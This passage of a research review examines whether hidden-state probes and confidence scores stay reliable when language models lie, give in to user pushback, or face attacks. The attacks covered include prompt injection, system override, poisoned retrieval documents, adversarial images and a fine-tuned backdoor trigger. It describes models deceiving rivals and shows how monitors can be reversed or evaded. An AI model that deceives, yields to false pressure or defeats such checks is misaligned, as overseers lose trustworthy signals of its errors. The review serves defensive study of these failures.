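Jayabahu compared probes trained only on allies with probes trained on both allies and rivals. The table gives their last-layer AUROC for the true value in conversations with rivals.

| Model | Rivals told a falsehood | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
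|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the model lied to every rival, but a suitable probe could still recover the truth perfectly from its hidden states. The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples and needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have. Even the allies-only probes scored 1.000 at some earlier layers and went wrong only at later ones, which is another reason to prefer middle layers.

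Training a new probe for each situation does not fully solve the problem. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 14 wordings of the instruction. When a new probe was trained only on allies for each wording, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe from a reference wording, used unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986. Both were perfect on allies, so a developer who validated them only where the model complied could not have told them apart.

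However, the unchanged probe is not always better. When Gemma had to work out the secret value from a comparison of two numbers, a probe trained on the simpler game scored as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the harder version reached 1.000. The prompt in the simpler game states the value, so the perfect scores there may reflect a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. In the harder version, no model deceived rivals reliably.

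The game also involves no persuasion, so it is only indirectly relevant to pushback, but it suggests one explanation for Tran's result. The model may tend to be most settled on the first answers that are correct, so a correctness probe could learn to detect either correctness or how settled the model is. Repeating an error might then make the model look more settled on it, even though the answer is still wrong.

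### When a conversation reverses the reading

Training on contexts where the true answer differs from the expected one solved the problem in Jayabahu's game, but it may protect only against similar contexts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts declaring an "opposite day", on which the model should give false answers, so that the probe could not rely on the expected answer.

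They then replayed prewritten conversations as though Gemma had taken part. In one, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Gemma's own accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

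A conversation about whether the model is conscious had a similar effect, though the "factual" answers there are more open to dispute. When the script had two copies of a model argue about consciousness, the reading switched back and forth with the side the model was taking. Openly fictional stories changed the reading much less. Lampinen and colleagues think the hidden states adapt to the role the model is playing, rather than reflecting a lasting change in what it has learned.

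The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so results from small models may understate the problem. The study used few conversations, most of them extreme. One fitted direction failed, but another may still have separated true from false.

### A direction linked to giving in

A monitor could also look for signs that the model is about to give in, rather than signs that its answer is true. In the study of eight models that also examined withdrawals, Aamir and Bin Adil searched for a direction in the hidden states that signals this. They used trivia questions on which a model gave in to some objections and not to others, and recorded the hidden states just after each objection, before the model replied. For each question, they subtracted the average state when the model kept its right answer from the average when it switched to a wrong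 one.

They decided in advance that a direction would count as usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70 on questions not used to fit it. All five models below 7 billion parameters fell short, scoring 0.57 to 0.68. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.78, Qwen2.5-14B 0.72 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.71. As a check, they used the same method to distinguish conversations with an objection from those without one, and it did so perfectly in all eight models.

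To test whether the direction helps cause the behaviour, they removed it from the hidden states at every layer of three models and counted how often right answers turned wrong.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Answers that turned wrong, before removal | Change after removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
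| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the switches in Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the switching must depend on something else. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that directions with a higher AUROC are more likely to have a causal effect. Three models are little evidence for that, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil did not try removing the direction in Qwen2.5-14B, which would have been a useful further test.

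The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objection. Each model saw each kind of objection only once per question, so the objections it gave in to always differed in kind from those it resisted on the same question. In a later check, directions computed separately for each kind of objection pointed broadly the same way, so wording is unlikely to explain everything.

#### Detecting that a model has already given in

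Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, report much higher scores, but their probes read the hidden state at the end of the model's reply. By then the model has already given in or held firm, and the probes can use the text it wrote, so they can't be used to predict whether the model will give in.

The study tested whether a probe for giving in on facts also works on opinions, where the model starts out neutral and the user presses it to agree. These are the AUROCs:

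| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, one probe is nearly enough for conversations about both facts and opinions, but in Llama, a probe trained on one kind performs much worse on the other. The steering vectors for facts and opinions were also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11). Training a Llama probe on a mixture of both kinds restored the AUROC to 0.92 on each, so again the information was available to a probe with suitable training data.

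### Whether internal signals stay accurate when a model gives in

Several results support the common hope that a model's internal signals continue to reflect the truth when pressure changes its answer. In the reasoning models that Li and colleagues studied, the reasoning often held while the answer changed, and the token probabilities just before the answer usually still favoured the right option. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) reports that when models went along with a user's false claim, an internal truth score stayed high while the score for their written explanation fell. The results for Jayabahu's lying model and for P(True) in Tran's study also support this hope.

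Other results contradict it. Tran's probe and token probabilities became much less informative after pushback, and Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed along with the model's answers. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) shows that hidden states also reflect the influence of the user's suggestion. The researchers used the hidden state at the end of each sentence of reasoning to predict how strongly a model leaned towards the right answer or the user's wrong one. Their predictions explained 74% of the variation in an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% in the smallest one. This does not rule out a separate truth signal, but a probe meant to detect it could easily pick up the user's influence instead.

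Differences between probes explain a good part of the conflict. The clearest evidence is that Jayabahu got scores of 0.006 and 1.000 from the same model and hidden states by changing only the probe's training data. When the measurement is taken also matters. Li and colleagues looked at the options just before the model chose one, in cases selected because the reasoning was right and the answer wrong. Tran scored the answer after the model had produced it, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer it has just copied from the user.

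Some of the remaining differences come from the model and the context. Tran's effect held up in only two of six models, and Baez and colleagues' two models organised the same behaviour differently. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, a text-only classifier did better than the hidden-state probe for one model, Falcon-H1R. A single objection to a trivia answer also influences a model much less than a long role-play conversation. No study has varied the model, the probe and the context together, so their relative importance is unknown.

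Information about the truth can therefore survive when a model changes its answer, but a probe trained on ordinary first answers can't be relied on to find it. Training the probe on conversations that include pressure may help, since this kept Zhang, Li and colleagues' probe calibrated after persuasion.

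## Internal signals under deliberate attack and tampering

Probes can fail even when nobody is attacking them. An attacker can plant text for the model to read, alter an input so that the confidence changes but the answer doesn't, or tamper with the model's training.

### Probes under adversarial instructions

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as by sending a message or making a payment. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether a probe trained on ordinary tool use still detects an agent's wrong tool calls during an attack. They ran three open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and counted a call as right only if it matched the benchmark's reference call.

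The probe read the last layer's hidden state just before each call, and its training data contained no attacks. The researchers then applied it to new tasks under three kinds of attack. Prompt injection hides a malicious instruction in data the agent reads, tool poisoning works through the tools, and system override uses instructions meant to displace the agent's own. They compared the probe with the entropy of the tokens in the call, their average log-probability, and self-consistency, which is the agreement among four versions of the call. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B:

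| Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Log-probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Prompt injection | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| System override | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

System override in this model was the only case where all three simpler signals beat the probe by a statistically significant margin. The probe fell slightly below chance, while the other signals held steady. Prompt injection and tool poisoning did not harm the probe, so an attack on the agent doesn't necessarily break the probe.

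In Qwen2.5-7B, token entropy beat the probe by 0.16 to 0.21 in every condition, including ordinary use, so attacks can't explain most of that gap. None of these differences was significant after correction for the study's 72 comparisons. The choice of layer may also have hurt the probe, since Stacey and colleagues found that last-layer probes transfer to new tasks much worse than middle-layer ones.

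The comparison leaves out the 311 steps (of 4,147) in which the agent failed to make a call it should have made. Token entropy and log-probability can't be computed for a call the model never wrote, so these signals would miss an attack that stops the agent from acting.

#### How far the result extends to question answering

Bhandari and Lingthep warn against extending their result to errors in ordinary text. The ranking of signals varies even within tool use, as Subramani and colleagues found that activations performed much better than token probabilities. In Tran's test, the closest one in question answering, a user's wrong suggestion harmed the probe and the token probabilities almost equally.

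Two other studies provide only part of the comparison. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) found that probes usually predicted errors better than token probabilities did, but they ran this comparison without any misleading text. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge factual statements falsely. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%, and linear probes could still predict its answers. However, they trained a new probe for each instruction and used the model's answers as labels, not the truth, so their result doesn't show whether a probe trained on honest answers would still work under such an instruction.

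### Planted text that makes wrong answers look certain

Many products retrieve documents and pass them to the model along with the question. An attacker who can add text to the source of those documents can influence the answer without access to the model. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, replaced two of the five documents given to Llama 3.1 8B with planted ones that supported a wrong answer. Compared with runs on clean documents, the model's average token probability was higher and ten sampled answers agreed with each other more, so both signals made the poisoned answers look more reliable.

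Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three models. They looked at questions that a model usually answered correctly on its own but usually got wrong after reading a misleading passage. The model's token-level uncertainty tended to be lower for the wrong answers than for the earlier correct ones.

Stated confidence did no better in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), where a model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Of the answers rated 5, 91.4% were correct with clean documents but only 61.6% with planted ones. The model still gave 75% of its answers the top rating after the attack, and the rating's AUROC was 0.489, about chance level.

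In the study by Ren and colleagues, the model under attack concentrated its attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of its input, on the planted documents and neglected the others. A linear classifier using these attention patterns separated poisoned cases from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 on three question sets, and it still worked when the model resisted the attack. However, the classifier detects planted documents rather than wrong answers, and all the planted documents came from one attack method that wasn't designed to evade it.

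#### Trained calibration under false claims

Planted text can also undo calibration that developers have trained for. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four decision models, which choose an action from a list and return a probability for it without writing out their reasoning. In each of the 1,440 tasks, the models had to click the right answer to a calculation on a simulated web page. In the attacks, an outsider's comment on the page gave either a wrong result or a false meaning for the numbers. The table gives the ECE in each condition.

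| Model | Clean page | Wrong result asserted | False meaning asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The two low values under attack have different causes. The wrong results had little effect on Jev 1.14, which stayed 80% accurate. Luna Decisions was only 45% accurate when the comment gave a false meaning, but its average confidence also fell, to 55%.

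Jev 1.13 got 838 tasks right on a clean page but wrong when a comment asserted a wrong result. Its confidence was at least 80% in 631 of these cases, so an 80% confidence threshold would have missed most of the errors. Telling the models to weigh outside claims cautiously made them less likely to accept a wrong result, but made three of the four models more likely to accept a false meaning.

Li, Wu and colleagues' figures suggest that a short reasoning step does less to restore robustness than they conclude. They compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base, using 48 tasks and the cautious prompt. Luna Decisions chose the attacker's answer 51.0% of the time. The chat model chose it 19.8% of the time with reasoning off and 4.2% with about 30 tokens of reasoning. Two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from switching to the chat model with reasoning off.

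### Image changes that reverse the confidence

Some attackers can target a model's confidence directly. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-weight models that answer questions about images. The attacker could read the model's weights and change each colour value in the image by at most 8 steps out of 255. People could notice the change in only a minority of images, and only on close inspection. The model's answer had to stay the same, character for character.

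The researchers attacked seven confidence measures, including token probability, hidden-state probes and a method of nudging hidden states that they had proposed in 2025. They lowered confidence on right answers and raised it on wrong ones. On clean images, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the question set. Under attack, it was 0.09 or lower in all 12 model and question-set combinations.

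An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the ranking is informative but reversed. At 0.08, a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one in about 92% of such pairs. Reversing the scores wouldn't solve the problem, because it would misrank the answers for unattacked images.

The reversal was this complete because the attacker knew which answers were right and in effect wrote that knowledge into the scores. The researchers also tested an attacker without this knowledge, who lowered high confidences and raised low ones. For the two measures that allowed a fair test, the median AUROC was between 0.29 and 0.44, still worse than chance.

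The attack is possible because a fixed answer determines only which token the model picks at each step, so the other probabilities and the hidden states can still change. Even when the attack also kept the full set of next-token probabilities close to the original, 62% of the reversal remained in one of the probes.

A filter that relies on such a signal can be worse than no filter. The researchers set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had blocked got through. In one test where half the answers were right, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%.

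#### Which models resisted

On short answers, almost nothing resisted. Out of 84 combinations of model, question set and measure, one stayed above 0.5, and only by an amount that chance could explain. It was a probe for Molmo2 4B on yes-or-no questions, where many right and wrong answers have the same text. If $w$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers have the same text, then

$$\text{AUROC}=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

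where the two $A$ terms are the AUROCs within each group of pairs. For this probe, $0.525\times0.567+0.475\times0.467\approx0.52$. The attack failed to reverse the ranking of identical answers, which made up about half of the pairs.

Long answers are rarely identical, so they were tested separately. Under attack, the AUROC of token probability collapsed in all four models, falling as low as 0.08 in InternVL3.5 2B. Two hidden-state probes held up in that model and in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, still scoring 0.58 to 0.62. In Gemma 3 12B and Molmo2 4B, the same two kinds of probe fell from 0.60–0.68 to 0.38–0.43. Neither model size nor the natural length of a model's answers explains the difference. Even the probes that held up were weak and would have been of limited use to a deployer.

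#### Why the trained defences failed

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues also trained new probes to give the same confidence before and after an attack. For Gemma on yes-or-no questions, the mildest version of this training produced a probe with an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.06 under attack. The most robust probe reached 0.39 under attack, but its AUROC on clean images fell to 0.63.

The training failed because a probe can't change the hidden states it reads. The attack moves those states along directions that also carry information about correctness. A probe can become stable only by ignoring these directions, but then it loses the information that made it useful. The best result under attack, for LLaVA, was 0.54, just short of the 0.55 the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for success. They didn't try retraining the vision-language models themselves, which might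 still work as a defence.

### A trigger planted in training

An attacker who controls a model's training can tamper with its uncertainty. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Uncertainty is Fragile* on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions so that a hidden trigger in the prompt would push the probabilities of the answer options toward equal while leaving the same option on top. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally, so an ordinary calibration test would not have detected the tampering.

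The trigger raised uncertainty on every test question in three models and on 97.2% of them in the fourth. This measure counts any increase, however small, so it doesn't show how flat the probabilities became. The attack transferred less well to medical questions in Mistral 7B, succeeding on 57.2% of them. Further fine-tuning on clean data had no effect on the trigger in that model, and deleting the fifth of its parameters closest to zero lowered the success rate only to 76.8%.

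A flattened distribution makes a model look unsure of answers it would get right, so it would probably cause needless abstention rather than confident fabrication. The attacker had to control both the training process and the data, so the study doesn't show that someone could plant the trigger just by contributing examples to another developer's dataset.

Later studies found that fine-tuning can damage calibration even without an attacker. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, significantly worsened calibration in open models. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, helped in some settings but much less in others. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning increased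 ECE by 13.1% on average across six models, while accuracy improved by 3.7%.

The damage also depends on when training stops. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), one more pass through the training data lowered the prediction-rejection ratio by as much as 0.29. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a deliberate attempt to induce sycophancy had little effect on calibration. When a model was rewarded for planted wrong answers, its ECE rose by only 0.006, which chance could easily explain.

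Unlike a hidden trigger, ordinary fine-tuning affects a model's behavior on normal inputs, so a developer can detect the damage by retesting calibration. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less reliable.

### What access each attack needs

Stated confidence seems the easiest signal to attack, since a user can change it through conversation alone. Obadinma and Zhu also lowered it with small edits to a question. The strongest attacks on internal signals required more access. The image attack needed the model's weights and control of the image, and the hidden trigger needed control of fine-tuning. However, several text-only attacks also seriously damaged internal signals.

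| What the attacker controls | Signal | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message in the conversation | Token probability and a probe | AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.65 | Tran |
| A comment on a web page | Trained action probabilities | Average ECE rose from 0.03 to about 0.36 | Li, Wu and colleagues |
| Some of the retrieved documents | Token probability and agreement among samples | Both rose on poisoned answers | Ren and colleagues |
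| The image, with the weights known | Seven internal measures | Median AUROC fell to 0.09 or lower | Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | Probabilities of answer options | Uncertainty rose on 97–100% of questions | Zeng and colleagues |

A plain instruction can weaken internal signals. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) tested 19 uncertainty methods on trivia and school mathematics with two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. Telling the models to sound confident made many of the methods worse at ranking answers. In GPT-4o mini, methods based on token probabilities declined most, while those based on agreement among samples declined less.

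That advantage probably depends on the attack. An instruction to sound confident doesn't favour any particular answer, so an unsure model can still give different answers each time it is sampled. A planted document that supports one wrong answer can make all the samples agree on it, as Ren and colleagues found.

Conversational pressure doesn't always make stated confidence less reliable, either. GPT-5.2 kept its stated confidence low when it gave in to De and Pavuluri's authority prompts. In Tran's study, pushback made stated confidence more informative but made the probe and the token probabilities less so. How much access the strongest known attack on a signal needs is therefore a poor guide to whether that signal will hold up in an ordinary conversation.

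Deeper access lets an attacker manipulate confidence more precisely. Planted text usually changes the answer and its confidence together, so someone who checks the answer may notice the attack. An attacker with access to the model's weights can raise or lower the confidence on each question without changing the answer.

The effect of the attacker's access is clearest when the signal stays the same. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues had a second, independently trained model judge whether each answer was right, then gave the attacker increasing access to the second model. The AUROCs are averages over 12 pairs of models.

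| Attacker's access to the second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.66 |
| None, so the attack targets only the first model | 0.57 |
| Accept-or-reject decisions | 0.60 |
| Numerical confidence scores | 0.48 |
| Weights | 0.29 |

An attacker who saw the decisions did not do clearly better than one with no access, but an attacker who saw the scores pushed the AUROC slightly below chance. A deployer who uses a second model as a check therefore has good reason to keep its scores private, although this check was fairly weak even without an attack.
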